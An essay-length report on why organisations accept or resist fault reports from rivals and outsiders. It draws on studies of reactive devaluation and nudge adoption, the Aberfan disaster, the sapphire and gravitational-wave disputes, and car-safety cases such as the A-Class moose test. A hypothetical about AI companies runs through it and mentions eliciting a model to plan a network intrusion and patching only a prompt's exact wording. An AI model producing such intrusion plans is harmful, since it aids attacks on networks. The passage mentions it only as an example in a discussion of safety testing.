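A report of a fault in a product differs from a proposal. Whether Alder's model explains how to disable an alarm does not depend on who would be pleased to hear it. But people who report faults usually add a recommendation, which is a proposal like Gorbachev's. If Birch reports a fault in the model and says Alder should therefore delay its release, Alder's staff can reasonably ask who gains from the delay. They may then also doubt that the fault exists, with much less reason.

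Suspicion affects readers more when the wording is ambiguous. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who they think wrote it. Safety reports contain many phrases that can be interpreted in different ways, such as "with minimal effort" or "in realistic conditions". A reader who trusts the writer will interpret them generously, but a hostile reader may take "minimal effort" to mean a week of work by an expert. The transcript of a model's reply leaves far less open to interpretation.

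Strong attachment to one's own group makes the problem worse. In *Respect and political disagreement*, people rated the strength of arguments about whether security agencies should use messages from social networks. They rated the other side's arguments as weaker, and the difference was largest among those who identified most strongly with their own side. An engineer who has spent years defending Alder against its critics may therefore judge Birch's letter more harshly than a new recruit would, even if both know the model equally well.

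People can also discount an outsider's evidence on one subject because they disagree with the outsider on another. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) reports that people find a speaker's economic advice less persuasive when they disagree with the speaker's moral views. In its model, this happens because following the advice comes to look like something the other group would do. Suppose Alder's engineers think that 80% of people like Birch's staff would delay a release over this flaw, but only 40% of people like themselves would. Delaying is then twice as typical of the other group, while going ahead is three times as typical of their own (60% against 20%). In the model, that makes them less willing to delay.

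Under further conditions the model produces backlash, in which people follow the advice less than if they had heard nothing. Suspicion of Birch's motives could not justify becoming less convinced of the flaw than before, but backlash in the model does not require a change in belief. An engineer could accept that the flaw is real and still dislike behaving like a Birch employee. The effect should be much weaker when the moral criticism and the practical advice come from different people, so a critic who campaigns against a company has reason to let someone else send it the test results.

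On the whole, a source's group changes how people judge its proposals and arguments. The experiments are much better evidence of this than the laboratory study, because the researchers controlled what people read. But the participants were individuals judging politics, and they had no way to check the claims. The results therefore don't show that an engineer who can reproduce an outsider's test would discount it by anything like the 36 points that separated Gorbachev from the unnamed analysts.

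### Rivals inside and outside the organisation

Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006), in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, found that people can prefer a competitor's idea to a colleague's when the colleague is also a rival, although group loyalty alone would lead them to prefer the colleague's. They compared reactions to good ideas from rivals in the same organisation with reactions to good ideas from rivals at a competitor.

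Chicago Booth's *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* reports three studies of MBA students, who wrote about their own experiences of rivalry, responded to scenarios and said how much time and money they would spend on learning about a rival's idea. In the first study, the more threatened people felt by an internal rival, the more they avoided that rival's knowledge. When the rival was external, people who felt more threatened pursued the knowledge harder.

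The second study examined the kind of threat people felt and found that they expected to lose more personal status by using an internal rival's knowledge than by using a competitor's, so they valued the internal rival's knowledge less. Using a competitor's idea can pass for vigilance or benchmarking, but taking one from a colleague who wants the same promotion looks like following.

In the third study, some participants first wrote a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves, which psychologists call self-affirmation. This made them less defensive about internal rivals' ideas. It also made them less eager for outside ideas, because they no longer felt the threat that had made those ideas seem urgent.

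These results suggest that Alder's managers would want to know what is in Birch's letter, since it comes from an external rival, but the experiments concerned good ideas rather than proof of a fault. A manager who copies a competitor's clever feature gains a better product and may get credit for spotting it. If she accepts a competitor's proof of a fault, she concedes that Alder missed something. She may have missed it herself, in which case she stands to lose the kind of personal status that participants feared losing to internal rivals.

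On the other hand, a fault that a competitor might publish threatens the whole company, and in the first study an external threat made people pay more attention. So the response probably depends on who reads the letter. Staff who built or approved the model might take the report as an accusation, while other staff might see it as useful intelligence about what Birch can do. An experimenter could test this by sending the same reproducible fault report to both groups under different senders' names.

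Even if a company paid more attention to a fault report, it might not be much more likely to accept it. The students said how much time and money they would spend learning about an idea and how likely they were to use it. Someone who studies a good idea closely will probably end up using it, but a company can study a fault report just as closely in order to rebut it.

The answer also affects how a manager should handle defensiveness. If a competitor's fault report hurts the way an internal rival's idea does, reassuring the team that built the model, for example by first saying that the flaw does not reflect on their competence, should help them accept it. If the report works more like a competitor's good idea, the same reassurance could make them complacent.

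Menon and colleagues' results apply more clearly to warnings from inside. Companies often have a separate team to test what the builders make, and the two teams may compete for budget and promotion. The builders may resist a finding from the company's own testers, then accept the same finding from a consultant. Chicago Booth notes that preferring outside knowledge can be very costly when the company already has the same knowledge. When a company acts on an outsider's report, it is worth asking whether someone inside had already reported the same thing.

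People sometimes treat members of their own organisation as outsiders. Maoz and colleagues found that hawkish Israeli Jews were suspicious of a proposal attributed to their own dovish government, while doves were not. A company's product division may be similarly suspicious of its safety team.

### Evidence that the recipient helped to produce

If distrust and wounded pride were the main obstacles, organisations should readily use evidence they had asked for, helped to design and had no reason to resent. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) examines a very similar case. It follows up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to government services.

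Most of the trials tested a "nudge", a small change to a letter or email that might lead more people to, for example, pay a fine or turn up for a police entrance exam. City staff designed the messages with the team's scientists, and legal and political objections were dealt with at that stage, before the trial began. Afterwards the city received a short non-technical report and a presentation. On average the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

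DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year contacting every department involved to find out which messages the cities had kept using. The cities had adopted a tested nudge after 20 of the 73 trials (27%). A later brief with the same title, by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), compares the results with forecasts by 118 people, including researchers, nudge specialists and government workers.

| Type of trial | Forecast adoption | Actual adoption |
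|---|---|---|
| Nudge had no effect or a negative one | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
| City had not sent such a message before | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| City already sent a similar message | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

The forecasters expected cities to respond strongly to the evidence, but the cities hardly did. Whether a city had already been sending some version of the message mattered most. The gap between new and existing messages stayed about the same when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within a single city, and when they controlled for the policy area, the seniority of the city's staff and many other features. Cities even dropped two new messages that had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

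DellaVigna and colleagues favour organisational inertia as the explanation. A city that already sends a reminder has a budget, a mailing list and a member of staff who sends it, so it only has to change the words to adopt the nudge. A city that sent its first reminder for the trial has to set all this up again when the trial ends. The cities that failed to adopt new messages had stopped sending anything, rather than choosing a worse version.

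The staff had not forgotten the results either. Of the 15 who mentioned remembering them years later, 14 recalled them correctly. When asked what would most help them adopt successful nudges, city employees ranked priority from decision-makers first and stronger evidence close to last. In the terms of Birch's letter, the evidence had reached people who believed it, but their organisation still didn't act.

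The finding that evidence matters little is less certain than the finding about existing messages. Cities adopted 30% of the clearly successful nudges and 25% of the others, but a rough 95% interval for the difference is −15 to +26 points. Adoption also rose with effect size, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, though that difference was not statistically significant. When cities adopted a nudge from a trial that had tested several, they chose the most effective in five of six cases. Evidence may therefore help an organisation choose between versions of something it is going to do anyway.

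DellaVigna and colleagues also cannot fully rule out that cities may have had firmer opinions, or fewer political worries, about messages they were already sending, since these are hard to observe. Distrust of outsiders is an unlikely explanation, because the cities had asked for the trials and helped to write the messages, and nothing suggests that they trusted the Behavioural Insights Team more when the letter was already in use. Pride of authorship might have played a small part. Adoption was 33% where a member of staff who had worked on the trial was still in the department and 19% where none was. But this gap could be chance, and the loss of know-how when staff left would explain it just as well.

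Inertia alone is therefore enough to keep good evidence from being used, but it may not be the main obstacle when the evidence comes from an enemy. A city that stopped sending reminders about fines also put no one in danger, and leaders would probably give a serious hazard more priority. The advantage of an existing routine still applies, however. If Alder already runs a set of sabotage tests before every release, an engineer can add Birch's requests in an hour, and Alder will run them on every later model. Without such tests, someone must first persuade a manager to create, staff and pay for them.

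### Complaints before the Aberfan disaster

Safety officials sometimes fail to act on warnings about matters of life and death. Turner studied three disasters: the slide of a colliery waste tip at Aberfan in 1966, a collision between a train and a heavy road transporter at Hixon in 1968, and the fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man in 1973. Their common features included neglect of outside complaints, rigid institutional beliefs, failure to comply with regulations, a tendency to play down emerging danger, and "distracting decoy phenomena", problems that draw attention away from the real hazard. In Turner's model, these accumulate unnoticed during an "incubation stage" until some event sets off the disaster.

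The National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines, piled waste from the local colliery on the mountainside above Aberfan, a village in south Wales. On 21 October 1966 one of these tips slid down on to Pantglas Junior School and nearby houses, killing 144 people, 116 of them children.

In 1963 engineers at the local council began warning the Board in writing about the danger from waste being tipped behind the school. They were qualified outsiders with no commercial interest in embarrassing the Board. Their letters were largely about slurry, the wet, fine waste left after washing coal. When part of the tip slipped later that year, the Board treated the slip as fine waste running off the surface, which would not affect the stability of the tip underneath. It stopped adding fine waste but went on adding the ordinary kind.

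The Board did act on the council's complaint. It dealt with the slurry but let the tip itself, which stood over a spring, keep growing. The engineer at Alder who blocked only the exact wording of Birch's request made a similar mistake. Outsiders often notice a danger before they understand its cause, because they see the effects but not the inside of the operation. An organisation that fixes only what the complaint describes can honestly believe it has responded.

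Of the three explanations, routine seems to explain most of this. The official tribunal blamed the Board and found that it had no policy on tips. The coal industry focused its safety work on dangers underground, and there was no established route for a letter about a tip. The Board's confidence in its own expertise may also have mattered, since its staff knew far more about mining than a council engineer did. But that confidence would have done less harm if someone at the Board had been responsible for checking whether tips were stable.

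A study that starts from disasters cannot show that neglected complaints help to cause them, or how often complaints are right. Suppose six in ten organisations dismiss outside complaints, and this has no effect on their chance of disaster. A researcher who picked three organisations at random would still find dismissed complaints in all three about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22). Three cases are enough for Turner's use of the sequence, as a model to guide discussion of other failures.

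Such a study also cannot separate the explanations. An inquiry's files may show that, in the same month, officials disliked the complainants, feared for their own reputations and had no procedure for dealing with complaints. DellaVigna and colleagues could tell more about causes because their records covered every trial, including the ones that cities acted on. An equivalent study of Aberfan would compare it with the Board's other tips, including those that neighbours complained about but that never moved.

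## How do scientists come to trust results from rivals and outsiders?

A recipient who lacks the skill to run a rival's test learns little from rerunning it. Alder can repeat Birch's requests by typing them in, but some physical measurements take years to reproduce. A laboratory that tries and fails must decide whether the original result was false or its own work was poor. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a group of physicists in Glasgow came to believe a Russian measurement before they had seen anyone make it.

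### A measurement that only Moscow could make

For about 20 years a team led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals had quality factors of up to 4×10^8 at room temperature. The quality factor, or Q, describes how slowly a vibration dies away. A bell with a high Q rings for a long time, and at a very pure pitch. If a crystal vibrates f times a second, the time in seconds for its vibration to shrink to half its original size is

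t = 0.22 × Q ÷ f

The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so at the highest Russian figure for Q, the vibration would take about 37 minutes to halve. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but none measured a Q above about 5×10^7, at which the vibration halves in less than five minutes.

They cared about the number because they were planning detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that general relativity predicts. These detectors bounce laser light off heavy mirrors, and the mirrors' own vibrations can hide the signal. In a material with a high Q, the vibrations stay close to one frequency, so they are less likely to overlap with the frequencies of the waves. If the Russians were right, sapphire was the best material known for the mirrors.

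To measure Q, a physicist hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, switches the field off and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade. The crystal loses some energy internally, and more escapes through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air. These losses add up:

1 ÷ Q(measured) = 1 ÷ Q(crystal) + 1 ÷ Q(apparatus)

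Q(apparatus) is the Q that a perfect crystal would give in the same set-up. Poor technique can therefore make the measured Q much too low, but it cannot easily make it too high. If the crystals' true Q was 4×10^8, a Western reading of 5×10^7 meant that seven-eighths of the lost energy was escaping through the apparatus. A false high reading would require a fault in the measuring system or something feeding energy into the crystal at the crystal's own frequency, and Collins considers both unlikely. Cheating would have been very easy, though, because an experimenter only had to put a false time scale on the chart.

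### Reasons for and against believing the Russians

The claim broke no physical law and contradicted no accepted theory, unlike claims such as cold fusion. Braginsky was also well known among gravitational-wave physicists. The Caltech theorist Kip Thorne had in effect sponsored him in the West for two decades. Other physicists had at first doubted or failed to understand Braginsky's analysis of the detectors, but it had become an important theme in the field.

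But the measurement depended on craft skill, and one scientist told Collins that it involved a great deal of "black magic". Western physicists could not tell whether the Russians had better technique or better crystals. The Russians let them think that the crystals might have come from a military programme, since early Russian work on sapphire was connected with cruise missile guidance. The Cold War had also left few personal ties between the two sides. A physicist in California could judge an unfamiliar American result partly by the university it came from, but had little idea how to rank Russian research groups. Robert Dicke, a famous American experimentalist, had publicly disagreed with Braginsky over one of the Moscow group's early results in another field, and some American physicists still considered the dispute unresolved.

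An American scientist told Collins that some in the West had doubts because all the very high readings came from Moscow. A Moscow scientist said certain Western universities had indicated that they did not trust the findings. Even so, several laboratories trusted the Russians enough to keep trying.

### How Glasgow came to believe

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow learning the technique. Soon afterwards, a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading, but the Glasgow physicists were already convinced within a few days of arriving in Russia, because the Russians worked carefully and seemed honest.

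Their belief then survived an apparently clear failure. Checkhov had left behind a piece of Russian sapphire that was supposed to have a Q above 10^8. Over three weeks the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of suspending it and never got above about 2×10^7. When they emailed Checkhov, he replied that he had checked the Moscow notebooks and this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that such a sequence would almost count as disproof of a paranormal claim.

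Collins pressed the leader of the Glasgow group, whom he calls Donald, on why he still had no doubts. Donald said that after a week's work with someone "you either trust them or you don't", which is a weak argument. But he also described how Checkhov would suggest a slight modification that improved the reading, or correctly warn that a change would make things worse. Donald could check these small predictions on his own apparatus, and someone who was bluffing would soon have got them wrong. Their success was good evidence that Checkhov understood the experiment, but much weaker evidence that anyone in Moscow had measured 4×10^8.

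Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. The group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, and in mid-June they measured a Q of over 10^8, the first such measurement in the West. A crystal grown in America gave a similar result, so the Russians' success had not depended on special crystals. A member of the Glasgow group then repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American-grown crystal, with no Russian present. Collins (2000) dates this measurement to about September 1999 in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, an earlier version of the article.

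The Stanford result was not fully independent, because the physicist who obtained it had been in the laboratory during Checkhov's visits. An Australian group offered a better check in July 1999, when it briefly reported reproducing the Russian results with tungsten wire instead of thread. The Glasgow figure of just over 10^8 showed that the Russians were right about sapphire in general, but it did not confirm their highest reading, which was about four times larger.

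### What the published method left out

The Glasgow group had been missing tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill that passes between people who work together. They had been hanging their crystals on steel piano wire, whereas Checkhov used fine Chinese silk. The Russians had reported in a book that a film of fat between thread and crystal was important, and had suggested pork fat, but no one could say exactly how much to use. Checkhov sometimes greased a thicker thread with lard, wiped it and briefly hung the crystal in it, leaving a thin ring of grease for the fine thread to sit in. At other times he ran the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method, found that it worked only with some people's skin, and began to record in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

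Collins gives several reasons why such details go unwritten. An expert may keep a trick secret, or a journal may have no room for it. Some things have to be shown, such as how much care to take over the clamp. Experts may also do something without realising that it matters. Or the expert and the learner may be paying attention to different things, so neither thinks to bring up a detail. For example, Checkhov used the shortest thread he could, because a short thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. Glasgow used longer ones, like those planned for the full-sized detectors. The Russians' book contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a rough diagram.

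Donald thought the main thing his group had learned was patience. They used to accept a figure if several runs in a morning agreed on it, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days. Collins compares this with learning to ride a bicycle. Someone who thinks it takes one minute to learn will fall off a few times and conclude that nobody can do it. Collins therefore suggests that scientists report how hard an experiment was, for example how many months and attempts the first success took, and how many a new sample takes now.

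In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. According to Feiten's summary in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, he concluded that the kind of skill needed to build one is learned best, and perhaps only, from people who already have it.

Safety tests can depend on unwritten skill too. Suppose Birch reports that its specialists got Alder's model to plan an intrusion into a computer network after three weeks of adjusting the model's instructions and tools. If Alder's staff try for a morning and fail, they learn very little, because an unskilled tester tends to get a reading that is too low, as with sapphire. Alder would do better to invite one of Birch's testers to work alongside its own staff, as distrustful governments have sometimes taken measurements together on site.

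### When nobody agrees on the right result

Someone who builds a laser can tell whether it works by checking whether it produces a beam. Scientists who disagree about whether something exists have no such test. Collins (1975), in *The Seven Sexes*, points out that the only direct sign that someone has used a skill properly is that they get the right result. When the right result is itself in dispute, one side can treat a failed replication as proof that the claim is false, and the other can treat it as proof that the experiment was bad. The scientists would need to know the right result to tell which experiments were good, but they would need a good experiment to find the right result. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress.

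A failure to detect an effect is strong evidence against it only if the experiment would probably have detected a real one. Suppose that an effect is as likely to be real as not, and that a laboratory would detect it with probability p if it were real and never report it if it were not. If p is 0.8, one failure to detect the effect lowers the chance that it is real from 50% to 17%. If p is 0.1, the chance falls only to 47%. After six independent failures, the chance is practically zero if p is 0.8 but still 35% if p is 0.1. Scientists normally estimate p by checking that the apparatus gives the right answer for something already known, but that may be impossible with a new kind of instrument designed to detect something nobody has seen.

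Collins's main example is an early search for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built a detector from a large aluminium bar that would vibrate when a wave passed. In 1969 he claimed to be detecting about seven signals a day. Other physicists were sceptical, partly because a universe that produced so much radiation would soon burn itself up. Six other experiments found nothing, but Feiten recounts that Weber found fault with all six, and some of his critics found fault with five.

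Collins interviewed physicists in the field between 1972 and 1975. Their reasons for believing some experimenters over others included the experimenters' personality, nationality, university and past failures, and whether they had worked together before. One physicist admitted that "all this has very little to do with science". Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish whose findings were valid. Feiten questions this inference, because physicists might have used personal impressions even if better criteria were available.

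By about 1975, most physicists had rejected Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, though Weber never accepted their verdict. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) attributes the rejection largely to the forceful publication of negative results. Physicists who had found no waves had been cautious, because their own experiments could have been at fault. Richard Garwin was the first to state in print, without hedging, that his result was negative, and others then did the same.

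The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin thinks the evidence mattered much more. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, he points out that Weber's critics exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's results. They analysed their own data using both Weber's preferred method and their own, and still found nothing. They also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, whereas Weber's method of analysis failed to detect such pulses. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false matches between his two detectors. He also reported matching signals in recordings that two detectors had made four hours apart.

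Collins replies that the test pulses need not have settled anything. An electrical pulse at one end of a bar differs from a gravitational wave acting on the whole bar, and *Changing Order* (Collins 1985) argues that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the comparison. In Collins's view, the test worked because both sides agreed to accept it. He also denies having said that Weber's critics were irrational.

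Franklin has the better of the argument about Weber. Nobody needs to know whether gravitational waves exist to see that signals recorded four hours apart cannot have arrived together. Mistakes of this kind offer a way out of the circle, because other scientists can recognise them whatever the right result turns out to be. Collins is right that a determined defender could still have found fault with every failed replication, but by 1975 that defence required far more special pleading than the criticism did. (Gravitational waves do exist. Laser detectors first registered them in 2015, but they were far too weak for a bar like Weber's to pick up.)

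There is also a tension in Collins's own work. Pinch (2013) argues that Collins treats tacit knowledge as real, but treats the outcome of the regress as something scientists construct between them. If some laboratories really have a skill that others lack, then there is a fact about which experiments were done well, even when nobody can yet establish it.

### Could trust have protected a mistake?

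Trust like that in the sapphire case could let an error survive any number of failed replications. The Glasgow physicists liked and admired Checkhov, so they blamed themselves when they failed to replicate his result, and they accepted his word when he changed his account of the crystal. A skilled and hard-working person who was mistaken or lying could have made the same impression. Collins, Evans and colleagues, who generally favour face-to-face contact as a way of making knowledge, accept that close circles can also serve criminal conspiracies.

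Collins's account gives good reasons to think that trust did not lead scientists to accept a false result here. The most important is that mistakes in this experiment tend to lower the reading. The Glasgow group could safely adjust the thread for weeks and keep the highest reading, because better technique only removes losses. If errors were as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, the highest of 20 readings would, on average, exceed the true value by almost two standard deviations, and a group that kept going until it got the answer it expected would eventually get it.

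The later measurements also did not depend on Checkhov's word. Glasgow had its own apparatus, one of the crystals came from America, and the Australians used a different support, so a false time scale on a chart in Moscow could not have affected the results. Collins mentions in a note that the Russians later found other properties of sapphire that might make it less suitable for mirrors, a finding physicists called "the Braginsky bombshell". This was evidence against interest, because a team that wanted above all to promote sapphire would have had little reason to announce it.

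Nearly all of this came after the Glasgow group had made up its mind. In early 1999 its belief was reasonable, based on the direction of likely errors and on Checkhov's small successful predictions, but it could have been wrong. The risk was fairly low because the group used its trust to decide how long to keep trying, and kept trying until it had its own measurement. An organisation that stops checking because it trusts a rival's engineers doesn't have that protection.

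### Patients who changed drug trials and farmers who were ignored

The Glasgow and Moscow physicists had at least trained in the same science, and could discuss clamps and vacuum pumps from the first day. People without scientific training face a harder task, even when they know something the scientists do not. Two well-known studies describe opposite outcomes. Steven Epstein wrote about AIDS activists in San Francisco who gained a say in the design of drug trials. Brian Wynne wrote about how officials disregarded the knowledge of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) compare the two in *Virtual diversity*.

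The activists objected to double-blind trials, and medical researchers did not at first credit them with any expertise. As well as campaigning, the activists studied the science until they could propose workable alternatives, and some of the scientists they had opposed eventually congratulated them. They also allied with researchers who had their own concerns about how trials were run. The trials changed, and some activists took on official roles in medical research.

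Fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills in Cumbria where sheep grazed, and scientists from the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food advised on how to handle the animals. The scientists ignored what the farmers knew about how sheep behaved on those hills and what farmers could afford to do, and made mistakes about both. Restrictions changed without warning or explanation. The farmers already distrusted government scientists because of past experience with the nuclear industry, and came to distrust them more. Collins and colleagues think the scientists could have corrected their mistakes quite easily, since they may have needed little more than basic information about sheep farming.

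The activists could state their objections in the language of clinical trials, so researchers could assess a design they proposed as they would a colleague's. The farmers did not speak the scientists' language and had little time or wish to learn it. Wynne emphasises that they felt the scientists' way of understanding things threatened their identity. The activists also had allies among the researchers, who could vouch for them and raise the same points in meetings that outsiders did not attend. Nobody in the Ministry seems to have done this for the farmers.

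Bargaining power probably mattered as well. A drug trial depends on patients who enrol, stay to the end and take only what the researchers give them, so it fails if enough patients object to the design and refuse to take part. The Ministry could impose restrictions without the farmers' agreement, and a farmer who refused to cooperate would mostly have harmed his own business. The Ministry's scientists needed the farmers' knowledge but didn't realise it, whereas the medical researchers could hardly overlook their need for patients.

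Epstein disagrees with Collins and colleagues about which of these advantages was decisive. Epstein gives most credit to political activism. Collins and colleagues accept that it may have made researchers pay attention, but doubt that the activists would have changed established practice without technical knowledge. The two cases cannot settle this, because the activists had all the advantages and the farmers had none. Both explanations could be right, since pressure may get outsiders a hearing and technical fluency may then let the experts see that the outsiders have a point.

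Power without expertise can change policy for the worse. Collins and colleagues describe how President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa declined to distribute antiretroviral drugs during the country's AIDS epidemic because of fringe scientific claims that they were unsafe and did not work. Campaigners and mainstream scientists eventually got the policy reversed, but by then many babies had been born with HIV infections that the drugs might have prevented. Similarly, during the scare over the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine, some parents had seen autism appear in their children soon after vaccination, and the press gave their accounts equal weight with the scientific evidence. The parents knew when the symptoms had started, but a single family's experience could not show whether vaccinated children developed autism more often than others.

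The farmers had a different kind of knowledge, because they had spent years watching the same hills and flocks they were making claims about. Collins and colleagues therefore want scientists to do the translating, by acquiring what they call interactional expertise, the ability to talk fluently with practitioners and judge their work without being able to do it. In the Brazilian fishing village of Siribinha, researchers who spent a long time with local fishers learned that the official spawning-season limits on fishing applied at the wrong time of year there. Changing the dates helped both the fishers and the fish, and none of the fishers had to become a scientist. Collins and colleagues also warn that a few superficial conversations can leave a scientist wrongly confident of speaking for a group.

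## What has made companies act on safety findings by critics and competitors?

A company may lose money by agreeing that a product it already sells has a fault, whereas the physicists who doubted the Russian sapphire readings wanted to know the truth because they had detectors to build. Some companies have still accepted such findings from magazines, campaigners and competitors within weeks, while others have resisted them for more than a year.

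### Crash ratings that carmakers called impossible

Until 1997, new cars in Europe had to meet only basic legal crash standards, and nobody published the results. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* recounts that buyers could not compare the safety of different cars. On 4 February 1997 Euro NCAP, a new testing programme backed by the British and Swedish governments and by motoring and consumer organisations, published ratings for seven small cars. It gave each car up to four stars for its combined results in a frontal crash test and a side-impact test, in which a trolley with a deformable barrier hit the driver's door at 30 mph.

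The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars, cars from Fiat, Nissan, Vauxhall and Renault got two, and the Rover 100 got one. The dummy's head missed the Rover's airbag and hit the front pillar, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*.

Manufacturers learned of Euro NCAP's ratings at once and rejected them. They said that nobody could make a four-star car and that cars would have to be "built like battering rams" to pass, in the words of *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) by The AA, a British motoring organisation. Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997). The AA says the industry's attitude began to change with that result.

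The manufacturers had claimed that four stars were impossible, so a single car could refute them. Volvo did not have to persuade anyone that Euro NCAP's staff were fair, and its competitors could buy an S40 and take it apart. But the S40 was bigger than the seven cars in the first group, so a maker of small cars could still have said that four stars were out of reach. Matthew Avery, who has worked with Euro NCAP since it began, told What Car? that the real breakthrough came in 2001, when the Renault Laguna earned five stars on an extended scale. After that, manufacturers competed for five-star ratings.

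Lost sales probably did less to make companies act than the Rover 100's fate suggests. Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* reports that the car's sales collapsed and that Rover stopped selling it six months after the results came out. But the two-star cars survived, and the Rover was descended from the 1980 Austin Metro, so it was probably near the end of its life anyway. For most manufacturers, a poor rating seems to have become a commercial problem only once a competitor had a better one to advertise.

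Some manufacturers soon thought Euro NCAP's tests worth paying for. Volvo's S70 got three stars in 1998. When Euro NCAP added a test in which the car hits a pole, Volvo commissioned one to show that the S70's airbags protected the head, and Euro NCAP raised the car's rating to four stars. It is hard to say when carmakers began to believe the ratings rather than just want good ones, because an engineer can design a car to earn stars without agreeing that they measure safety.

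### The Mercedes that rolled over

On 21 October 1997, just after Mercedes-Benz began selling the A-Class, its first compact car, the Swedish magazine *Teknikens Värld* put one through the "moose test", in which the driver swerves without braking, as if to avoid an animal. The car rolled over. The Charlotte Post (1997) reported that Mercedes at first denied there was a problem. But other magazines and newspapers could borrow an A-Class and try the test themselves, and Automotive News Europe's *Autos must pass many moose tests* (1997) listed their results.

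| Date in 1997 | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September | Vi Bilägare | Ran on two wheels |
| 21 October | Teknikens Värld | Rolled over |
| 23 October | Le Figaro | Passed |
| 25 October | Auto Zeitung and Stern | Ran on two wheels |
| 26 October | TÜV, Barcelona | Passed |
| 27 October | Auto Bild | Rolled over |
| 28 October | Stavanger | Ran on two wheels |
| 31 October | Mercedes-Benz, with stability control | Passed |

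The two early passes did not show that the car was safe, because whether a car tips depends on its tyres, its load and how sharply the driver turns the wheel. If a car has rolled over twice in a manoeuvre that a driver might need to make, passing other tests shows only that it does not always roll over.

Mercedes could still have argued that such a swerve would overturn any car. A German newspaper, the *Thüringer Allgemeine*, tested this by driving a Trabant, an East German car with 1950s technology, through the same manoeuvre. The Trabant passed, according to The Seattle Times' *A-Class Benz Failed Test, But Lowly Trabi Passes* (1997). Like the Volvo S40's four stars, this result showed that a maker could meet the standard.

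By 31 October Mercedes was testing a remedy, its electronic stability program (ESP), which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. The company offered to fit ESP to the 2,600 cars already on the road, then halted all deliveries for three months to redesign the chassis. Burrell (1997), in *Cars*, reported the halt on 13 November, just over three weeks after the Swedish test. According to Readly's *Buying & selling modern classics in the real world* (2023), Mercedes changed the suspension and tyres and set the rear wheels further apart, which cost 300 million marks.

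Mercedes therefore heard of the problem by 21 October and had probably accepted that it was real by the end of the month. The chassis redesign is stronger evidence of this than the offer of ESP, because a company might add a safety system just to calm its customers but is much less likely to redesign a chassis for that reason.

Mercedes seems to have acted because any motoring journalist could repeat and photograph the test, and because the failure threatened sales of Mercedes's other models. None of these accounts mentions an order from a regulator. In Automotive News Europe's *Mercedes A-Class moose test crisis recalled* (2017), Jürgen Hubbert, a senior executive at the time of the crisis, recalled daily crisis meetings for more than a month and said everyone agreed that the future of the brand was at stake. A maker of cheap cars with no reputation for safety might have resisted longer.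 It also helped that Mercedes had delivered few of the cars and could still change the design.

Companies' own accounts do not reliably show when they accepted a finding. Hubbert recalled a strategy of going to the public "with the whole truth", and Mercedes-Benz's *Car Safety* says that the company "reacted immediately". Neither account mentions the denial that newspapers reported at the time.

In January 1998, Mercedes let outsiders check the repair by inviting more than 450 journalists to a test track in France. *Analysis of driver-vehicle interactions in an evasive manoeuvre* examined more than 2,000 runs from the event. Five cars carried instruments that recorded how the driver used the steering wheel and pedals and how the car responded. Such records make it possible to distinguish a weakness in the car from rough driving, which the first tests could not do.

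### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

After the Mercedes A-Class rolled over in a moose test, carmakers wanted a single standard for the test. One expert told Automotive News Europe that manufacturers should not set the standard and that cars should be tested in many different conditions. Companies can design cars to pass a single predictable test, as Volkswagen later did by programming diesel cars to lower their emissions when they detected a laboratory test.

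The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to show European governments that diesel cars could be clean in real driving. It expected to find good examples in the United States, which had strict limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. In 2013 it hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars. The engineers fitted each car with portable measuring equipment and drove it on ordinary Californian roads. They drove one of the cars almost 4,000 km, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that two of the cars were also tested at the California regulator's laboratory.

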